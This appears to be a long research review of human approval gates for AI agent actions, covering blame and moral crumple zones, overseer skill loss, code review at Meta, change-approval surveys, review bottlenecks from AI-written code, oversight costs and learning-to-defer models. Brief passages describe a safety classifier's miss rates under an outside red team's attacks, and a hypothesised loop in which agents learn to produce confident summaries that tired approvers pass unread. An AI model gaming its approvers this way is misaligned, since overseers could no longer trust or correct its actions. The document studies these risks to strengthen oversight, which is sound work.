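Software can also weaken a person's sense of having caused an outcome. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people have no instinctive sense of agency over the outcomes of commands they give to a computer. It therefore recommends designs that make people reflect on their responsibility. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people consciously felt less responsible when they worked alongside a virtual agent that could act, although their brain activity showed that they were tracking their own actions more closely.

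The choices an interface offers can also affect how responsible people feel. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations. Some could choose among six actions, while a support system limited others to one. Those with a single option felt less morally responsible when the drone crashed, but they did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible than the other group did.

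An approval prompt with one prominent button may have a similar effect. If others then hold the approver fully responsible for the outcome, the approver will carry much more responsibility than they felt when approving the action.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The public then sees the operator as faulty, rather than the technology.

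One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but partly because they had wrong information from the plant's instruments.

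Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The manufacturer already knew that these sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. News reports focused on the pilots. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying software does.

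In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's original automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was disabled while Uber's software was driving.

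Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its screen indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians gave another. The public blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and by the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer after months of work.

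This contrast suggests that an approval gate could easily create a crumple zone. Investigators can find the approver's name in the log on the first day, but they may need months to find out why the agent proposed the action, why another check missed it and why the approver had 200 other requests that morning. But Elish chose these cases to explain the idea, so they can't show how often the nearest person gets too much blame.

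### Experiments on blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested part of the idea with stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a second driver who can intervene, and either can be a person or a machine. In one kind of story, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerves. In the other, the main driver is about to hit the pedestrian and the second driver fails to intervene.

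When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a person or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. In the second study, a fully autonomous car got an average rating of 75.6 for blame and causal responsibility. A machine driver with a human backup got 59.5 for the same mistake. The published regression implies a rating of about 70 for the human backup.

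This resembles what happens when an agent proposes a bad action and an approver lets it through. Having a person at the gate may reduce the blame on the machine. In these studies, the machine's rating also included the company that made the car. Participants rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent, so a belief that machines can't do better doesn't explain the difference. The effect did not appear in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

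*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people held a human more responsible for a morally bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. The proposed reason is that people see an AI as less autonomous, so they see the human as the one who could have chosen differently.

How much the AI decides for itself seems to affect who is blamed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes stories in which an AI and a person make money by hacking bank accounts. If one told the other to hack the accounts, participants blamed the person more, whether the person gave the order or carried it out. If the order was only to make money and the other party decided to hack, participants blamed whoever did the hacking, human or AI. An approver who accepts an exact command may therefore be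 blamed more than one who approves a general goal and leaves the method to the agent, which would be an unfortunate side effect of showing approvers the exact action.

Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such bias. Their participants read about driving, medicine and military decisions, and blamed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine. In their third study, blaming one party more meant blaming the other less, regardless of which was human. The results match those of Awad and colleagues when only one party is at fault, but leave uncertain how people divide blame when both are.

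Even if the approver gets the blame, someone else may have to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research in which people held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

Participants in these experiments read short stories in which it was clear who had made a mistake, whereas colleagues and managers usually have to work this out from incomplete records. None of the participants approved an AI agent's action at work. The experiments make it plausible that approvers get too much of the blame, but they don't establish how often this happens.

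### When an approver is answerable

What people tend to blame and what they should blame are different questions. The argument that an approver should answer for a bad outcome can be set out in four premises:

1. The approver knew what the action would do, or could have found out.
2. The approver could have refused it.
3. Refusing would have prevented the outcome.
4. Anyone who could knowingly have prevented a harm, and didn't, owes an explanation for it.

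If all four premises are true, the approver owes an explanation. The words "or could have found out" are needed because approvers could otherwise avoid having to explain themselves by never reading anything. Any of the first three premises can be false even when the log shows a valid approval.

Suppose the database owner has ten seconds to approve 400 new rows. The owner can refuse, which would keep the old prices in place, but nobody can check 400 rows in that time. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took a median of 16 seconds to judge even the shortest description. If the owner could have held the request until the afternoon, they are answerable for approving something they hadn't read. If a manager requires an answer within ten seconds and penalizes delays, the manager should explain why the check was impossible. The owner may still have to explain why they did not object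 to the rule.

An analyst with no power to refuse can't be answerable for failing to stop a price change, even if they had read everything and knew the prices were wrong, because the retailer would have published them anyway. They may still be answerable for failing to warn anyone. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise, as long as they acted for their own reasons. On this view, an analyst who was happy to approve prices they knew to be wrong deserves some blame for that choice.

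An approver can also have a formal power to refuse that is hard to use. If every refusal leads to an argument with the head of retail, the analyst can press "reject" but has good reason not to. The company is then partly responsible for the resulting approvals.

The third approver works outside their field. The pricing specialist assigned to approve the database write has time to read the request and power to block it, but doesn't know that another system also reads the price table. Reading more carefully would not have revealed this, because they didn't know what to look for. They are answerable for the write only if they had reason to realize they lacked the expertise and could have passed the request to the database owner. Otherwise, whoever made them the approver should explain the choice. This case is easy to overlook because the log records an approval freely given by a qualified employee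 after a reasonable reading time.

To hold an approver answerable for a decision, others must also be able to reconstruct it. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether they could undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened. If the log recorded what the approver saw, how long they had to decide and what would have happened if they had refused, an investigator could test the first three premises instead of assuming them.

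### Measuring a person's share

The premise that refusing would have prevented the outcome is about a single decision. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer have proposed a way to measure how much a person contributes over many decisions. It uses entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain something is:

human share = H(outcome, given what the automation did) / H(outcome)

The person's share is 0 if the automation's output predicts the outcome perfectly, and 1 if the output doesn't help predict it at all.

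Suppose a model labels half of all price changes "publish" and half "hold", and the pricing specialist makes the final decision. A specialist who always follows the label has a share of 0. One who overrides 10% of the labels of each kind has a share of 0.47, because 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision remains once the label is known. One who overrides 1% of each kind has a share of 0.08.

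The share can be low for a good reason: a sensible specialist will rarely overrule a model that is nearly always right. As the model improves, the specialist contributes less to the outcomes, but the log still lists the specialist as the approver of every change. Someone who sees only the log will probably overestimate the specialist's contribution.

The measure is useful mainly for deciding whether a company can credibly describe a process as under human control. It doesn't show whether the person's influence is useful, since a specialist who ignored the label and tossed a coin would have a share of 1. Because it is an average, it also can't settle who is answerable for a single decision. Someone with a share of 0.08 might have clearly seen the one bad price that mattered and approved it anyway.

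### Accountability or misplaced blame

The case for named approval is that a person has to answer for what an agent does, because the agent can't. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since society can't hold machines to account in the same way. A named owner also gives investigators someone to ask, and the experiments on shared monitoring show that people check more when they expect feedback on their own performance.

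The case against naming an approver is that a company can do it in a minute, without giving that person the time, information or authority to do the job. The company then has a record of human approval and someone to blame. If the public also blames the machine less when a person was involved, as in the car experiments, the company has less reason to fix the machine.

Both arguments can be right, since they describe different gates. A named owner who can examine the action and refuse it improves accountability, especially if someone later checks the owner's decisions. An owner who can't examine or refuse the action mostly protects the workflow's designers from blame. It would help to also name the person who decided how many requests the approver gets, how much time they have and what they see. That person would have to explain any failure of the gate that no approver could have prevented.

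### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

An approver who starts with enough time and expertise may still lose the ability to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: as a system does more by itself, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare case in which the system fails.

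They describe two ways this could happen with AI agents. Approvers who no longer do the work lose the skill and awareness of context they need to judge it. The approvals may also become training data. A tired approver accepts confident summaries that are easy to skim, and a developer who treats approval as a sign of success trains the next agent to write more of them. The approver then has even less reason to look closely.

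If they are right, the knowledge premise can become false over the years even though the approver's name, authority and reading time stay the same. The retailer's pricing specialist might have set prices by hand for a decade before the agents arrived. After three years of approving tables, they may no longer notice a price they would once have found odd.

This is a position paper, and some of its claims have better evidence than others. Research on automation has documented skill loss for decades. Much of the newer evidence concerns people who use AI to do their own work, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Approving an agent's actions is a different activity, and someone who approves ten actions a week and otherwise does the job by hand may lose no skill. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as potential and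 don't show that it has occurred.

One of the three objections they consider is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt in time. Searching and authorizing do differ, but that doesn't prove people can't learn to authorize well. Feedback seemed to help the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study after only three tasks.

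Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can be wrong, that using them takes the same attention that automation erodes, and that they don't help with long shifts or approvers who lack expertise. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment supports this argument, since a clearer screen made people more confident without helping them catch more errors. But in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, approvers caught many more bad actions when the screen showed the right facts, which supports the objection. Better tools seem worth having, but they can't replace decisions about workload and staffing.

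The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are reliably aligned with what people want. They answer that nobody has demonstrated this, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that training on human preferences can't fix the problem if tired people supply the preferences.

A more modest version of this objection is harder to answer. Even without perfectly aligned agents, a company could take people off routine approvals if an automated check caught more than the reviewers do, as Anthropic's classifier did in its trial. Mitchell and colleagues allow for this. They recommend automated checks for whatever needs no judgement and limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that people are asked only when their judgement matters. But people who get fewer requests also get less practice, which is the irony Bainbridge described.

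Their other remedies are meant to preserve that practice. Approvers would regularly do the underlying work without AI, record their own view before seeing the agent's, and rotate between tasks. Nobody would give an approval that benefits them. The company would also plant known errors to see whether approvers catch them, and treat a miss as a reason for a break or retraining. Planted errors would provide the individual feedback that helped in the monitoring experiments. They are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a manager could use the results in performance reviews. An approver who expects that may start refusing anything that looks like a test.

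## Code review and change approval in working organisations

Software companies have kept records of who approved what for many years, though few companies plant errors to test their approvers. In code review, a programmer's proposed change waits until a colleague has read and accepted it. IBM's Michael Fagan described formal inspections of finished programs in 1976, but reviewers now usually look at one small change at a time. Of the practices that closely resemble an approval gate for agents, code review has been in use the longest. In both, a specific action waits, a person can refuse it, and the software records the decision. One difference is that the author of the code has usually been another person, who could explain the change and learn from the reviewer's comments.

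### How a change finds its reviewer

A company can decide in advance who reviews which files. On GitHub, a project can list people or teams beside the folders they look after in a file called CODEOWNERS. GitHub requests a review from those owners when someone proposes a change to their folders, and the project can block the change until one of them approves. This arrangement is much like the preassigned gates in Kotalwar and colleagues' simulated teams. It is simple, but the list goes out of date when people change jobs, and an entry that names a whole team doesn't specify which member will review the change.

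A recommendation system suggests reviewers based on their past work. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built and tested several of these systems. An engineer making a change at Meta writes a summary and a test plan, then chooses people or teams to review it, either from a list of suggestions or by typing names. The change can go ahead after one acceptance.

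Meta's first system for recommending code reviewers, from 2018, relied on who had written or reviewed the code before. Engineers complained that it suggested people who had since moved to other projects. Meta trained its replacement on 4.3 million examples of candidate reviewers. The most useful predictor was how long a candidate had spent looking at the same author's earlier changes, which accounted for 34% of the total importance. The number of reviews the candidate had been given accounted for 31%, and whether the candidate had edited the files before accounted for only 5%.

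The system therefore learned to predict who was likely to review a change, who may not be the person most likely to find a mistake in it. At the retailer, a similar system might send the database write to whichever employee had handled the most requests from the same agent. Rigby and colleagues acknowledge that researchers studying reviewer recommendation usually assume that whoever reviewed a change was a good choice.

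### Meta's three trials

Meta tested its changes in randomized trials on its own engineers. Time in review includes waiting and active review, but not the time the author spends reworking the code.

| Trial | What Meta compared | Sample | Time in review | Time spent reading each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | New recommendations with old ones | 82,000 changes | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
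| Winter 2023 | Rankings that did and didn't allow for workload | 28,000 authors | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Spring 2023 | A team plus one named person with a team alone | 12,500 authors | 11.6% shorter | No detectable difference |

The new recommendations in the first trial were clearly more accurate. One of the top three candidates took part in the review 73% of the time, compared with 59% under the old system. The recommendations also appeared much faster, and authors clicked on them 27% more often, but the reviews were no quicker. Earlier research at Microsoft and the software company JetBrains had found that recommendations were often obvious to authors, so many of Meta's authors may have chosen the same people without help.

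The third trial covered changes for which the author had assigned only a team as reviewer. Authors do this when any member can do the review, or when they are changing another team's code and don't know whom to ask. Meta suspected a bystander effect, in which each member assumes that someone else will respond. For half of the authors, the software added one named reviewer, picked at random from the three people it ranked highest.

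This is probably the best workplace evidence that a responsibility signal changes what people do, because the trial was large and randomized and the people were doing their ordinary jobs. The result also fits the laboratory studies of shared checking, in which people checked less when they thought a partner was monitoring the same process.

However, the trial measured speed, not how many defects reviewers caught. Meta tracked reading time to make sure that people weren't rushing, but the circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues suggested that reading time is a weak measure of attention.

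Part of the gain may also have come from slower reviews for other authors. Meta randomly assigned authors to groups, but the same engineers could review for both. An engineer named on one request might have handled it before a request addressed only to the team. Reviews would then be faster in the first group and slower in the second, so the difference between them would overstate the benefit. After one developer raised a similar concern, Rigby and colleagues checked changes that already had a named reviewer and found no detectable slowdown. They do not report a similar check for requests that went only to a team.

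The trial can't separate the effect of naming someone from the effect of naming someone suitable. A third group, in which the software named a random team member, would have shown how much suitability mattered. In the first trial, better recommendations alone did not shorten reviews, which hints that most of the effect came from naming someone.

### Sparing the busiest reviewers

Expertise routing can overload the people it favors. If one engineer is the best reviewer for most changes, a good recommendation system will keep sending work to that engineer. In the second trial, Meta tried to prevent this by dividing each candidate's score by a penalty for recent work:

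adjusted score = original score / e^(0.1 × workload)

Meta measured workload as the time a candidate had spent reviewing in the past week. Each extra unit of workload lowers the candidate's score by about 10%, and seven extra units halve it. Meta reordered only the top five candidates, to avoid suggesting idle people who knew nothing about the code, and left the choice of reviewer to the code's author.

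A simulation using past reviews had predicted that the top candidate's workload would fall by 73%. In the trial it fell by about 18%, because authors often chose someone further down the new list. They picked the top suggestion for about 20% of changes, down from 30%. When the less busy candidate was also a reasonable choice, authors accepted the suggestion.

Developers could override the software's choice of reviewer because they knew something about who understood the code. An AI agent that sends its own requests for approval might not have that knowledge. If the retailer's software sent the database write to the pricing specialist because that employee was the least busy, the agent would have no reason to object that the specialist was the wrong person.

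Other companies had mixed results. According to Rigby and colleagues, Microsoft used a similar penalty and cut review time by 14% to 21%, depending on the project. The telecommunications company Ericsson examined 47 changes by hand, concluded that its version reduced neither waiting nor workload, and decided not to introduce it. Meta kept its version because it spread the work a little more evenly.

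### Approval by outside boards

Some companies send changes for approval to people outside the team that wrote them. The approver may be a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes to the company's systems. Boards help companies show that nobody can write and release a change alone, as some regulations require.

DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, has surveyed software professionals about change approval. The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) draws on six years of research and data from more than 31,000 people. It uses cluster analysis to group teams by performance, and statistical models to relate performance to how teams work. The performance measures include how quickly a change reaches users, how often teams release, and the change failure rate, which is the share of releases that cause a problem.

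DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that, in the 2019 results, approval by people outside the team was associated with slower delivery. The research found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It did find support for one way that formal approval could cause more failures. When approval is slow, teams save up changes and release them in larger batches, which are riskier. An analysis of the 2014 to 2017 surveys, quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, also found that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and recovery, and found no correlation with the failure rate.

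Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a similar result from separate research. Sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability, business results or failure rates. But effective change management in general correlated strongly with availability, so the research is not an argument against controlling changes.

One reason DORA gives is that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. It recommends that a colleague review each change during development, that automated tests catch errors, and that risky changes get extra scrutiny. The board would coordinate teams and make decisions such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier launch. The 2019 research also found better performance where people knew every step between submitting a change and getting it accepted.

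None of this proves that boards slow companies down or fail to prevent errors, because nobody assigned boards at random and companies with a board may differ in many other ways. A bank with a 30-year-old payment system would probably release software slowly even without a board. DORA also notes that companies add approvals after failures, so frequent failures may be a cause of having a board as well as a result.

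For the same reason, a board could prevent failures and still show no correlation with them. Suppose 20% of the bank's releases would fail without a board and 10% fail with one. If 10% of releases also fail at a start-up with no board, a survey will find the same failure rate at both companies, even though the board has halved the bank's failures. Survey answers also depend on how well people know their own company's failure rate.

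The evidence on speed is easier to believe than the evidence on safety, because waiting for a committee takes time. But the surveys do establish that companies with heavy approval processes can't cite lower failure rates as proof that the processes work.

### When AI writes most of the code

People still wrote nearly all of the code when Meta ran its trials. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, as AI took over most of the writing. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, and merging it adds the changes to the product.

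The company met the goal in the tenth month. By then it labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. He and colleagues estimate the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to developers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is a 46% rise in output, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

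The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while its number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
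| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments each month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without a comment. Pull request volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, so even with only 21% receiving comments, people commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. Each reviewer seems to have given close attention to about as many changes as before and approved most of the additional ones without comment. *Habituation at the Gate* attributed the drop in the share of pull requests with comments to habituation, but it could also come from reviewers spreading a fixed amount of attention over more requests.

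### Whether review was the bottleneck

Waiting times suggest that reviewers fell behind. The time within which 90% of pull requests went from first commit to completion rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell. For pull requests that got a written comment from a person, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall time fell because the company let more changes bypass this kind of review, not because reviewers had caught up.

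After adjustment for size, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human response to completion than others by the same author in the same month. People wrote about 9% more comments on them, but the pull requests did not go through more rounds of revision.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The AI-written changes may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture. The company also sent some changes through automated review and approval. If these were the easy ones, the changes left for people would take longer even if no reviewer was overloaded. The review figures come from one company, with no similar company for comparison, so other changes in its review policy could explain part of the trend.

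It is also unclear what the company lost. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, authors opened more bug fixes in the same part of the product, but also more new features, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

That result has at least three possible explanations. The human reviews that disappeared may not have been catching much, the AI reviewers may have caught the same errors, or the measures may have missed the damage. The measures don't cover outages, security holes or code that will be hard to maintain. Also, a company undoes a bad change only after somebody notices it, and fewer people were reading the code. Independently checking a sample of silently approved changes would help decide between these explanations.

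Naming one reviewer might help this company less than it helped Meta. It helps when a request waits because everyone expects someone else to take it. If every reviewer already has twice as many requests as before, assigning a request to one person may move it to the top of their list, but their other requests then wait longer. The study by He and colleagues did not test different ways of assigning reviewers. They recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes need no human review, and tracking the code that nobody reads.

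Review is less uniform in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organizations that develop AI. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for much of it.

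The group the paper calls fleet operators had the lowest rate of human review, which fell below 30%. But people had reviewed only about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written code. Their work may always have needed less review, or they may have had fewer colleagues to review it. The method also misses AI use that leaves no trace, so some pull requests in the comparison group probably contained AI-written code.

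### More code than releases

If review holds back AI-written software, the amount of code should grow faster than the number of finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, find this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared how each group's activity changed.

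Commits, the small units in which programmers save their work, rose by about 40% with autocomplete. The total rise was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own, but releases rose by only 30%.

The 180% and 30% figures are not fully comparable. The 180% includes commits by autonomous agents, but the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases, because the agents can't publish a release themselves. Excluding these agents, the comparison is between 140% and 30%, which is still a large gap.

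Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the previous one, and σ measures how easily more output from the previous stage can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Because σ is low, extra code is of little use without more human work.

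Developers using autocomplete changed 3.28 times as many lines of code. From this, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files at the next stage, and the same calculation gives the increase at each later stage. The table shows the predicted and measured increases, along with the measured increases for agents that work alongside the developer.

| Stage | Autocomplete, predicted | Autocomplete, measured | Agents alongside the developer, measured |
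|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | Starting value | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 54% | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 19% | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% | 20% |

In this model, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.4% if AI helped with nothing else. Agents raised releases by more than that, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to their help at later stages, such as preparing whole pull requests.

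The model fits well, but it has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to only five measured increases. It also doesn't identify which human work is in short supply. Demirer and colleagues suggest review and the launch of finished products, but their main results don't include review times. Much of the decline happens before review could cause it. With agents, the increase falls from 741% for lines of code to 65% for pull requests opened, and a reviewer normally gets involved only once a pull request is open. The later fall from 65% to 20% could be due to review, testing, planning or a fixed release schedule.

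Some of the gap may have causes other than a bottleneck. AI tools tend to write longer code for the same job, which inflates line counts, though Demirer and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect commits or releases. A release can also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases wouldn't show. Releases also take time, and the measured effect was still growing gradually during the 30 weeks after adoption.

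Faster approval would also not help a company whose customers don't want or can't find its product. The number of new iPhone apps per month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow.

The studies by He et al. and Demirer et al. therefore support different claims. The company's records show that review was under strain and that the company kept up by having people review a smaller share of its code. The GitHub data show that more code leads to far fewer extra products than one might expect, and review is one of several possible reasons.

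### What human oversight costs

Approvers' time can also cost more than the AI they supervise. According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an agent that performs a customer service task in banking, while the language model frequently accounts for 20% to 25%. Variable costs grow with the number of tasks and exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance.

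McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, presents this as typical of such an agent. It does not name a bank or explain how it calculated the shares, so the figure is best treated as an informed estimate.

The estimate is plausible because human review is expensive even when people review few cases. For a related task, signing up new bank customers, McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs. If oversight costs three times as much as the model overall and experts review 15% of runs, each reviewed run costs 20 times as much in human time as in model use. McKinsey therefore advises companies to reduce the number of cases that need a person and simplify the remaining reviews, rather than concentrate on cheaper models.

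The proportions differ for programming, where agents use much more computing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. At $100 an hour, 12 minutes of a reviewer's time costs about the same.

A high share of costs going to oversight doesn't mean that a company is spending too much on it. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee the agents, and the total cost per customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. Oversight's share also rises whenever models get cheaper. If oversight makes up 75% of variable costs and the model 25%, halving the model's price raises oversight's share to 86%, even though the company pays its approvers the same amount.

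## Models of who should approve what, and of the waiting it causes

Whether approvers are worth what they cost depends on how much harm they prevent. A company can estimate this for a gate before installing it. Let b be the share of actions that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the share of good actions that the approver wrongly refuses. Let L be the loss from a harmful action and W the cost of a wrongful refusal. The gate pays if:

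b × c × L > cost of review + cost of delay + (1 − b) × f × W

The left side is the average loss the gate prevents per action, and the right side is what the gate costs per action.

Suppose 2% of the retailer's price changes are harmful and each harmful change loses it $5,000, so the expected loss without a gate is $100 per change. A review costs $4, and the approver refuses 5% of good changes at a cost of $20 each. Before counting delay, the gate costs $4 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $20, or $4.98 per change. At a catch rate of 17%, the rate Anthropic's testers managed early in a session, the gate prevents $17 of expected loss per change. At 5%, their rate after 50 or more prompts, it prevents $5 and only breaks even.

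All of these costs are invented, and other values can reverse the answer.

| Share harmful | Loss if harmful | Catch rate | Saved per action | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5,000 | 17% | $17.00 | $4.98 |
| 2% | $5,000 | 5% | $5.00 | $4.98 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.01% | $5 million | 5% | $25.00 | $5.00 |

If only one change in a thousand is harmful, even a perfect approver barely saves more than it costs. But a poor approver is worth having when a rare mistake would ruin the company. A company that could not survive a $5 million loss should value preventing it at more than the $25 average.

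### A person behind an automated check

Many companies will already have an automated check when they consider adding a person. For them, the relevant catch rate is the share of harmful actions missed by the check that a person then catches. In Anthropic's trial, people caught six of 116 such commands, or about 5%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

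People blocked 14.6% of the commands that the check also blocked, but a smaller share of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and software.

The check also leaves fewer harmful actions for a person to find. A check as good as Anthropic's would remove about $89 of the $100 expected loss per price change. A person reviewing after it, who caught the same commands as the testers, would remove another 57 cents at a cost of about $5. A harmful change would have to cost about $43,000, instead of $5,000, for that review to be worth its cost. This fits Anthropic's advice that users should still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

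These figures may not hold for an approver who has information the check lacks. Anthropic's testers worked in an unfamiliar test environment, so they had little information beyond the command itself. The retailer's pricing specialist knows about the minimum price in a supplier's contract, which a check without access to the contract could not find in the 400 rows. A specialist who caught 80% of what the check missed would save about $9 per change, which is more than the review costs.

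*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) builds this difference into a mathematical model. The software has access only to a post's type, such as whether it contains a sensitive word, while a human reviewer sees how harmful the individual post is. With more data, the software can estimate the average harm for each type, but not which posts of that type are harmful. People are therefore most useful for types whose posts vary a lot in harm, even if the average post is clearly harmless. The model assumes that reviewers always judge correctly, which the experiments with human approvers contradict.

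The approver's advantage may also be temporary, because a company can give the check the knowledge it lacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. If the retailer gave the check access to a database of its supplier contracts, the specialist would add less, at least on contract minimums.

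Review still takes computation when models replace people. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-LiteMAS*, measured three multi-agent systems and found that choosing the next agent and reviewing work accounted for 31.7% to 43.5% of the text the models processed. They avoided some of this processing by having a cheap model screen each result and send only doubtful ones to a stronger reviewer.

### Learning to defer

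When a company has several possible approvers, it also has to decide who gets which action. Learning to defer is a method that trains a model on past decisions to determine which cases it should decide itself and which expert should get each of the rest. Older methods sent people the cases the model was unsure about. Learning to defer also estimates whether a given person would do better, since a case that is hard for the model may be hard for the person too.

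With unlimited time, each case should go to whoever is most likely to get it right, whether that is the model or a person. Because this could overload the best experts, as at Meta, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, add a limit on each person's workload. Their system, DeCCaF, has three parts:

- A classifier estimates how likely each case is to be, for example, fraud.
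- A second model estimates how likely each expert is to be right about the case.
- An assigner looks at a whole batch of cases and chooses the assignment with the most expected correct decisions, without exceeding anyone's workload.

Assigning requests as a batch matters because the best expert for one request may be needed more on another. Suppose the pricing specialist and the data analyst each have time for one request. The specialist has a 95% chance of judging either request correctly. The analyst has a 90% chance on a routine price cut and a 60% chance on one that involves a supplier contract. If the routine request arrives first and goes to the specialist, who is more accurate, the analyst gets the contract request and the two make 1.55 correct decisions on average. Swapping the requests raises the average to 1.85.

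Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on bank account applications that an alert system had flagged as possible fraud. The team was a classifier and nine simulated analysts, each with a limited workload. The six scenarios differed in how many applications the system flagged and how costly a false alarm was compared with a missed fraud. Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and was clearly better than the alternatives in five of the six scenarios. Compared with assigning cases at random, it reduced the cost by 1% to 19%.

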